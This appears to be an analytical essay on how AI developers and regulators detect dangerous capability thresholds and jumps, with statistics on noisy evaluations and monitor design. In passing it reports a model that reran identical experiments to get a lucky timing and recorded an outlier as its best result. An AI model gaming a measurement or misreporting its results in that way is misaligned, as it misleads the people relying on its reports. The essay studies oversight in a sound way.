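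To keep the weaker ASL-2 safeguards under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to map the most likely ways a model could cause harm and test the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities. It had to put as much effort into the tests as a realistic attacker would, and forecast how far the results might improve before the next round. If this work failed to show that the model was well below a threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had passed it, apply ASL-3 safeguards, and check that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3.

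The evidence was hard to interpret. In a small trial that Anthropic described in Opus 4's system card, people drew up plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with help from the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. That is a large effect, but a high-scoring plan does not show that its author could produce a working weapon.

Noise can delay an alarm or bring it forward, depending on the burden of proof. Suppose the dangerous level is a true score of 50 and the test has a standard error of 5. A developer that waits for confirmation might act when a model scores 60, two standard errors above the dangerous level. A developer that has to rule the danger out, using the same margin, would act as soon as a model scored more than 40.

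| Standard error of the test | Score at which the developer acts if it must rule danger out | Score at which it acts if it waits for confirmation | Time between them if scores rise 5 points a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 45 | 55 | 6 months |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 1 year |
| 10 | 30 | 70 | 2 years |

Noisy test results make a developer decide later that a threshold has been reached if it waits for confirmation, and earlier if it has to rule the danger out. Under Anthropic's rule, a more precise test could spare the company safeguards that its model did not need. A developer that may wait for confirmation has less reason to improve an imprecise test, because unclear results let it carry on as before.

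Anthropic still controlled what the alarm would require, however. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards than from one of the few employees able to steal it. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows that a company can make an uncertain alarm easier to accept by reducing what the alarm requires.

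In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic had predicted that models might spend a long time in this position, where it could not show that they were close to a threshold or that they were safely below it. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3 of the policy, nine months after the Opus 4 decision. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial had not settled the question either, partly because developers had stronger models by the time such studies finished.

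If Anthropic had waited for confirmation that a model had reached the capability threshold, it would have spent nine months releasing increasingly capable models without ASL-3 safeguards. Over roughly that period, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from less than two hours to 12 hours.

### From test intervals to risk reports

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the compute rule and the six-month rule with regular risk reports. In each report, Anthropic describes its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and says whether it believes it has crossed any thresholds. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

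Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all public models and any internal models that Anthropic judges significantly riskier than the models in earlier reports, either because they might act against human intentions or because they could automate research. The report describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication.

Between reports, Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds just mentioned, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination.

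The new rules are better suited to jumps in one way, because they do not depend on where a gain came from. A jump from fine-tuning counts as much as one from a larger training run. The comparison is always with models that Anthropic has already analysed, so a series of minor improvements will eventually add up to a significant one, much as a CUSUM accumulates small deviations.

But the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that a model poses greater risks, so someone has to notice the jump first. The policy does not require any particular test by any particular date. If the company recognises the risks of an internal model only while preparing its next report, the public may not read about them until about seven months after the model came into use. This delay consists of the six months between reports plus the 30 days that the earlier report was allowed to leave out.

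A larger gap is that Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, the skill in which Claude Mythos Preview made one of the clearest jumps of 2026. The model could reliably write working exploits for Firefox. The earlier policy had listed cyberattacks as a capability to keep under assessment, but Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3 removed the reference without explanation. The 30-day rule for internal models does not mention hacking either. Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos Preview voluntarily.

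Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy also lacks the general instruction to treat a model as having passed any threshold that the company cannot rule out. This makes little difference for chemical and biological weapons for now, since Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. For other thresholds, Anthropic decides whether it believes a model has passed them and explains why, except that it has tied the threshold for automated research partly to the rate of AI progress.

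Anthropic was already relying more on judgment before it rewrote its policy. Version 2.2 let it rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. METR's task-length estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so Anthropic probably could no longer use this test. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

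According to Williams and Freund, who analysed the rewrite for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause development. An evaluator with that incentive will be tempted to treat an ambiguous result as noise. Version 3 reduces the temptation by dropping the implied promise to pause, which should make declarations more candid but also means that a declaration has weaker consequences. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change and came to view it more favourably, but they still object that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework".

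Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes in capability with scale as a limitation of its misalignment analysis. If such a change occurred in an internal model soon after the report's cut-off date, outsiders would depend on Anthropic's staff to notice it.

### OpenAI's two stages

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company sets in advance, for each automated test, a score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has reached the threshold, or ask for a deeper, more expensive investigation with expert attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluators or laboratory studies.

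The deeper investigation is effectively a repeat measurement using different methods. It can take a long time, and what the company does in the meantime matters a lot.

On 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, its strongest model of that year, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, its highest cybersecurity threshold. The announcement followed several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, according to the news agency ANI (2026) in *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI tightened security, expanded its testing and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to help. It also paused some of its work and slowed the model down, as Constantin (2026) reported the same day in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

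Confirmation came on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded from further evaluations that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The second stage took 25 days. That was a short delay even at the current doubling time, which implies that time horizons grow by about 17% over that period. Because the first restrictions were already in place, the delay also did less harm than it would have under a rule of waiting before imposing any. The company had taken a similar precaution in July 2025, when it applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model needed them.

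Acting early required extra computing, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. OpenAI was revising the whole framework by then, though in its September announcement it still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

This design is weakest at the first stage. If no automated test measures the skill that has jumped, no score will reach its preset level, and the group may have no reason to ask for further testing. Most benchmarks, for example, failed to measure skill at solving open mathematics problems. Experts who use the model daily may notice such a jump before any test detects it, so a developer also needs a way for their reports to start an investigation.

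### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind tries to detect when a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability, which it calls a critical capability level. Its early-warning tests have an alert threshold, a lower score that should indicate when a model could reach the critical level before the next round of testing. The company says it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the existing margin between the threshold and the critical level.

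The indicator in the first section rises by 1 point per check towards a capability threshold of 155. Suppose the developer also sets an alert at 153. In the gradual crossing, the indicator reaches the alert at the fourth check and the threshold at the sixth, so the developer has two checks' notice. If the rise accelerates to 2 points per check, the indicator reaches 154 at the fourth check and 156 at the fifth, which leaves one check's notice. In the jump, the indicator goes from 152 to 160 at the fourth check and passes both the alert and the threshold. The test still detects the jump, but the developer has no time to prepare safeguards.

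Setting an alert threshold below the critical level worked as intended in 2025. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and it sped up its work on safeguards in response. The strongest argument for a separate alert is that a company can begin work that takes months without having to claim that a model is already dangerous. However, the margin between the two levels depends on a forecast of how much capabilities will grow between tests, and a forecast that extends the recent trend does not account for a jump.

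### What the law requires

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to do a full risk assessment before they put such a model on the EU market. They also agree to run lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points along the way that they choose themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development.

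Signatories must also update their report to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must do so at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The Code requires a safety margin too. Developers choose its size, but it must allow for capability gains after the assessment and for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do.

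California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, likewise leaves the choice of tests to developers. Large developers must publish a policy that explains how they set and assess thresholds, and they must review it every year. When they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Williams and Freund find the content of Anthropic's risk reports broadly consistent with what the two sets of rules expect.

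These rules limit how long a developer can go without reporting, but they cannot make it detect a jump sooner. If an internal model's capabilities jump the day after a quarterly summary, the state may not hear about it for three months. The report it then receives is the developer's own assessment, which leaves out anything the developer's tests missed.

### Wait for confirmation, or act first?

One argument for waiting for more evidence is that safeguards slow down products and block some legitimate users, and the strictest ones may be more than any single company can implement. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Developers are unlikely to accept such demanding safeguards because of one noisy test, and a policy that required them to do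 so would encourage them to evade it.

Precaution can also make a threshold uninformative about new models. Once a model has passed all the quick tests, every later model will pass them too, so the developer will never again be able to rule the danger out, and the threshold will count as reached for each new model. Anthropic also found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting other companies and governments to act. A confirmed finding would have been more persuasive.

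The argument against waiting for confirmation is that it may come too late, as in the biology trial that newer models overtook. An unnecessary safeguard and a missing one also do different amounts of harm. Let C be the harm from an unnecessary safeguard, L the harm from a missing one, and p the probability that the model has passed the threshold. Adding the safeguard is better when pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + L).

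| Cost of a missing safeguard, relative to an unnecessary one | Act when the chance is above |
|---|---|
| 19 times as high | 5% |
| 4 times as high | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| One nineteenth | 95% |

A developer that waits until it is 95% sure a model has reached a threshold acts as if an unnecessary safeguard were 19 times as bad as a missing one. That is very hard to defend for a model that might help someone kill many people. The calculation leaves out the value of waiting for more information, but a developer can keep testing after it acts, as OpenAI did with Astra.

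A developer should need less evidence to apply a safeguard that does little harm if it proves unnecessary. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company use interim measures if it could not apply ASL-3 at once, such as blocking some of a model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If a missing safeguard does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, acting is justified once the chance that the safeguard is needed reaches 5%. For an interim measure that gives the same protection but does a tenth as much harm when unnecessary, that threshold falls to about 0.5%. A single suspicious result is enough reason for a measure that does little harm and that the developer can reverse. A long halt to development needs stronger evidence, because it does far more harm if unnecessary and may give a less careful competitor the lead.

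## What happened when Anthropic tied a threshold to the rate of progress?

Most capability thresholds describe something a model can do, such as helping an attacker make a weapon. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also depends on how quickly its models are improving. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, and wants to notice it early. It reported an upward bend in its capability trend on 7 April 2026 and declared that it had met the threshold seven months later, on 10 November.

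### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities. It compares the new rate with the one it would otherwise expect and with "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen without significant help from AI.
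- It must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to" automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

A footnote defines extended progress as progress over at least three model generations. This minimum applies to the old rate, so that a brief period of unusually fast progress can't set the standard for comparison. The policy sets no minimum duration for the new rate, although a single jump would hardly make further acceleration likely. Because Anthropic may "expect" a doubling, it doesn't have to measure one first.

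The threshold requires only that AI plausibly caused part of the doubling. Anthropic had used a stricter test in April, under version 3.1 of the policy, when it asked whether AI alone had doubled the pace.

Attribution matters because a rule based only on speed would also raise an alarm when a company hired more people or bought more chips. In April, Anthropic described the overall pace as a way to rule out the feedback loop, since AI can't have accelerated progress if progress hasn't accelerated. This reasoning can fail if good ideas are becoming harder to find, because AI could then be doing much of the research and only keeping progress at its old rate.

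### April: one model above the trend

Anthropic introduced its measure of acceleration in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The measure takes the two-piece fit that Ho and colleagues had tested and applies it to the models that set a new record on the AECI. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

A simplified example shows why the breakpoint matters so much. Suppose a model arrives every quarter, the old trend is 3.4 points a quarter (13.6 a year), and only the newest model departs from that trend, by 5.8 points, as Mythos Preview did.

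| Readings used for the second line | Slope, points a quarter | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Last 3 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Last 4 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

All three ratios come from the same high score. A monitor that raises an alarm at 2 would do so only in the first case.

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards, but it did not know whether later models would continue the new trend. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

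1. Anthropic had traced the gains to particular research advances, and the people responsible said in interviews that AI had not helped them significantly.
2. The slope up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier, weaker models. Any help from Mythos Preview itself would show up in its successors.
3. Technical staff put the boost to their own productivity at about four times, on average, compared with using no AI. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress.
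4. Colleagues had claimed in the first weeks that the model had made major discoveries by itself. When Anthropic followed up these claims, the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admits that they are also the evidence it is least able to support publicly, because the advances are secret, though it gave external reviewers more detail. The point about earlier models is correct, but it also exposes a weakness of the slope ratio. If a new model speeds up research, the speedup can't show up in the ratio until the model's successors arrive, so the measure lags by at least one model generation.

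Anthropic gave the most weight to its experience of using the model every day. Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. One of the failures in the system card involves noise. While trying to make a program faster, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to try to get a faster time by chance. It recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes listed a stable median of about 7.58.

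In a survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher. If the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff with that opinion could be from almost none to about a quarter. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than for any previous model.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had made a similar case about Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not establish this. METR criticised the staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could replace researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated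 R&D" section* notes that much of the evidence was not public.

Anthropic had partly answered the last objection in its April system card. It argued that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving AI that a model would need very broad skills, or extreme skill at something central to the research, to double the pace of progress. METR's later estimate suggests that the pace roughly doubled anyway.

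### How much faster must researchers work?

Anthropic's third reason depends on how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the rate of progress takes far more than doubling the work researchers do. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

Capability grows partly through larger training runs and partly through better methods. In the policy's example, each contributes a factor of three, for ninefold growth a year. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If training runs still grow only threefold, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27. That equals three years of progress at the old rate, so methods must improve three times as fast as before.

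Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes nine times (3²) the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

More generally, suppose AI multiplies researchers' labour by U and methods then improve U^β times as fast. Since training runs and methods contributed equally at the start, the overall pace is (1 + U^β)/2 times the old one. Cotra's assumption sets β to 0.5. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the overall pace would take a boost of about 40 times, roughly ten times the fourfold boost its staff reported, which implies a β of about 0.3.

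| Boost to researchers' labour | Pace of progress if β = 0.5 | Pace of progress if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (staff survey in April) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 12 times (staff reports by November) | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 40 times | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Under both assumptions, Anthropic was right in April that a fourfold boost was not enough. But by November, according to Cotra, employees were informally reporting a boost of about 12 times from internal models, which is above the threshold under one assumption but below it under the other. The formula also doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that sustaining a doubled pace now takes a boost of about ten times.

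Employees' reports are unreliable for such a calculation, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. A count of the code they produce is more objective. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote a few per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. It also reported that its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, concluded that coding tools alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagreed.

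### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the models it had in use on 15 July. One of them, Model 2, appeared to be stronger than Anthropic's best public model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it would stay internal. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts the gap between the two at 1.5 AECI points, much smaller than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

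The report said that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that METR read later, which was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup factor was just below 2. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly be more than 2. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

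METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". That is a fair criticism, because although Anthropic's public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate, readers could not tell whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97.

In Anthropic's defence, its threshold is met only if the company observes or expects a doubling. A company whose best estimate is 1.9 times does neither, even if it considers 2.1 times plausible. Plausibility is enough only when judging what caused the doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

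### METR's assessment

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. METR takes no payment for such work, although developers give it access to models and free use of them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that during the 11 weeks, METR examined test results for released and unreleased models, along with figures on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

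Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence.

The public evidence comes mainly from the AECI. METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025 and got a slope ratio of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR judged that models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for that estimate. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may have sped up less.

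Outsiders can check little of this, so METR's independence matters. It also helps that the result seems to have surprised METR's team, which, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration.

METR published its findings on 5 November. The same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on what it had observed in current ones.

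### A line at 2 and an estimate of 1.9

METR's slope ratio was 1.9, just below the threshold of 2. If the uncertainty behind the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 and a well over 90% chance that it exceeds 1.5. The data are therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the ratio exceeds the threshold.

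METR will not soon have enough data to distinguish 1.9 from 2.0, which would require an error about six times smaller. The error of a slope is inversely proportional to the length of the record to the power of 1.5, so the record since the bend, now about a year long, would have to be more than three times as long. This assumes that the new trend holds steady and that the old slope is known exactly, and neither is likely.

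The choice of method changes the ratio by more than the difference between 1.9 and 2. METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a jump at the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If there was such a jump, a fit that doesn't allow for one counts part of it as acceleration.

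The choice of baseline can determine whether the rate of progress crosses the threshold. According to dprkay, the new trend is about 29 points a year. Dividing that by METR's ratio of 1.9 gives an old rate of about 15 points a year. Anthropic's April figure for the old rate was 13.6, which would make the ratio 2.1, provided Anthropic has not rescaled the index since.

| Analysis | Slope ratio | Doubled? |
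|---|---|---|
| New trend against Anthropic's April baseline | 2.1 | Yes |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | Just short |
| Jump at the first Mythos model, then a steeper line | 1.63 | No |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 | No |

An analyst who wanted a particular verdict could find a defensible method that produces it. Fixing the breakpoint, the baseline and the choice of models in advance would help, but Anthropic's policy doesn't specify any of them. It says only that the old rate should cover at least three model generations and come from a time when AI contributed little.

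Mowshowitz's account shows that conclusions about the rate of progress depend heavily on which models the analyst includes. With only public models, someone could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, to about 1.7, in a later card for a Haiku model. Including recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 and made a single jump a poor explanation.

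Two of the internal models, though, have the same dates as public models, and dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. They score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than their public counterparts, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If dprkay is right, the scores in each pair share much of their error, so the internal models are only partly new evidence.

For an early warning, 40% is a high probability. Under the previous section's rule for weighing safeguards, it justifies acting whenever a missing safeguard would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary one. Cotra went further and concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That reading treats "about twice" as twice, which fits the policy's purpose better than it fits the policy's wording.

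### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and everything else to about 1.2 times. That would fail Anthropic's April test, which required AI alone to have doubled the pace, but it easily satisfies the July wording.

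METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the trend first bent. Its reasons are redacted, so readers largely cannot check this attribution.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers a different explanation. On this account, the roughly twofold speed-up of the public ECI frontier in 2024 came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's own trend bent in late 2025, by a similar factor. Perhaps Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI and got the same one-off gain. Nobody had credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

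This explanation fits METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers together. If OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, including its models raises the earlier rate and makes the later change smaller. Anthropic's policy compares the new rate with the fastest extended progress that the company has "observed" without much help from AI. If that includes progress at other companies, OpenAI's pace after 2024 belongs in the baseline, and Anthropic is much further from a doubling.

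Both accounts may be partly right. Reinforcement learning could have sped up progress in late 2025, and AI assistance could have sustained the faster rate after the first gains ran out. This is close to METR's view as Cotra describes it. METR had data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to give its judgment more weight. But the public evidence can't rule out nostalgebraist's version.

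A one-off gain from a new training method would leave progress at a new, steady rate, as happened at OpenAI after 2024, while a feedback loop should make progress faster and faster. The policy requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, which is meant to distinguish the two cases. A slope ratio measured once can't distinguish them.

### Where the seven months went

| Date in 2026 | Event | Position on a doubling |
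|---|---|---|
| 7 April | System card for Mythos Preview | Slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3, but not because of AI |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 of the policy takes effect | An expected doubling counts |
| 14 August | Risk report on models of 15 July | Public version: not yet; private version: just below 2 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment and review | About 2; threshold plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 10 November | Amended stock-market filing | Threshold met, on expected progress |

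Some of the time was spent waiting for data. In April, the evidence for a bend came from a single model. The next two releases, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, set no new record, so they could not add to that evidence. The next public record came in June, with Claude Fable 5. A second reading after a bend roughly halves the smallest change in slope that a monitor can detect, so anyone relying on released models would have found the two-month wait hard to avoid.

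Anthropic also wanted to see whether the new trend would last. That was reasonable in April, when one unusually large model could explain the departure from the earlier trend, but less so by August, when the company's private estimate for models already in use was close to 2.

Finding the cause of the bend was harder than detecting it, because the changepoint methods show that a process has changed but not why. To look for the cause, Anthropic interviewed its researchers in April, and METR later spent 11 weeks on data that no outsider had seen before. METR still called its estimate of AI's share tentative.

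Only part of the seven months should count as detection delay. If METR is right that other factors mattered more in late 2025, Anthropic's verdict in April was probably correct, because progress had sped up but AI was not yet the main reason. The delay began when the threshold was crossed, and METR finds it plausible that this had happened by 15 July. The declaration came just under four months after that date. At 29 points a year, the AECI would rise by about 9 points in that time, which would have taken more than eight months at the old rate.

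Little of that later delay had a statistical cause. The indicator in Anthropic's private August report implied 1.97, and METR's estimate in November was 1.9, so the evidence about speed had hardly changed. Anthropic had switched from basing its verdict on what it had observed to basing it on what it expected, which the policy had allowed since July. It may have had good reasons to wait. It thought its August estimate was more likely too high than too low, Model 2 was only a small step forward, and by November it had results from more internal models. Outsiders can't judge whether those results justified the change.

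An earlier declaration would have required little of Anthropic. Under the policy, a company that meets this threshold promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. Without that evidence about competitors, Anthropic plans measures such as ambitious security research and full logs of all important AI development work.

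The firmest new obligation is external review. If a risk report covers models above the threshold and has significant redactions, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a version with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Before this obligation applied, external review was optional. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request a review, but Mowshowitz noted in August that it had not done so.

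## How can a monitor stay stable and still catch a jump?

In the spring of 2026, anyone following Anthropic's trend through released models had to wait two months for a second useful reading. A monitor does have to wait for later models to get evidence of an acceleration, but it can get evidence of a jump by retesting the model that jumped the same week.

### Repeat the test at once

Suppose the 5-point noise in the quarterly example combines random variation between runs, with a standard deviation of 4, and errors in the test itself, such as tasks that happen to suit the model, with a standard deviation of 3. (Variances add, and 4² + 3² = 5².) Averaging n runs divides the first variance by n but doesn't change the second, so the standard error is √(9 + 16/n).

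| Runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3 |

When a first run gives 52, above the alarm line of 50, the monitor immediately runs the same model four more times. If nothing has changed, the new runs might give 43, 47, 41 and 45, an average of 44. If capability has jumped to 60, they might give 58, 54, 61 and 55, an average of 57. The expected average is 57.1 with a jump and 44.3 without one. The second is above 40 because part of the high first reading probably came from the test and will recur. The two expected averages are about four standard errors apart, so four extra runs are nearly always enough to tell whether capability has jumped.

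If the monitor keeps an alarm only when the average of the four new runs also reaches 50, about 96% of false alarms disappear within days. The chance of dismissing a real jump to 60 is below 0.3%.

The amount of random variation a monitor has to remove depends on the test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 real software issues, ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly, did not reduce the spread. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a word or two. One run went on to produce a working fix, while the other put its patch in the wrong place.

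They also calculated how many runs of each model a comparison needs. The figures below are for a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Real difference (percentage points) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of each model | 36 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

So a large jump on a broad test hardly needs repeat runs to confirm it, and the extra runs matter mainly for borderline readings. Even with them, much of the error remains. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the issues. For a random sample of 500 tasks, that score has a standard error of 2.1 points. About half of the variance comes from luck in the runs and half from the choice of tasks, so five runs would reduce the error only to about 1.6 points.

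Long single tasks are much noisier. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting one model upgrade on its coding task takes about 21 runs of each model, and that telling the tested agents apart takes 39 to 113. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished a task in some runs but not in others. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) gave models an expense-claims task three times. Qwen scored 0.80 on the first run and 0.10 on the third, while Doubao scored 0.10 every time. More runs would improve the estimate for Qwen, but Doubao would probably keep getting the same score.

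Repeating the test also doesn't correct errors that every run shares, such as wrong human timings, so the monitor still needs a second test with different tasks.

### Run a fast rule and a slow rule together

CUSUM, the running total of deviations from the baseline, detects small lasting shifts well but can be slow on large ones. With the alarm threshold at 5 standard deviations, it gives a false alarm about once in 930 checks. If the total is at zero when scores jump from 40 to 60, it has only a 7% chance of crossing the threshold at the first reading after the jump.

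The monitor can add a second rule, an immediate alarm for any single reading above 57.5. This raises the chance of an alarm at the first reading after the jump to 69%. Noise alone triggers the new rule about once in 4,300 checks, so the two rules together give a false alarm roughly once in 765 checks. For someone who follows 41 benchmarks every quarter, that means one false alarm every 4.7 years instead of every 5.7.

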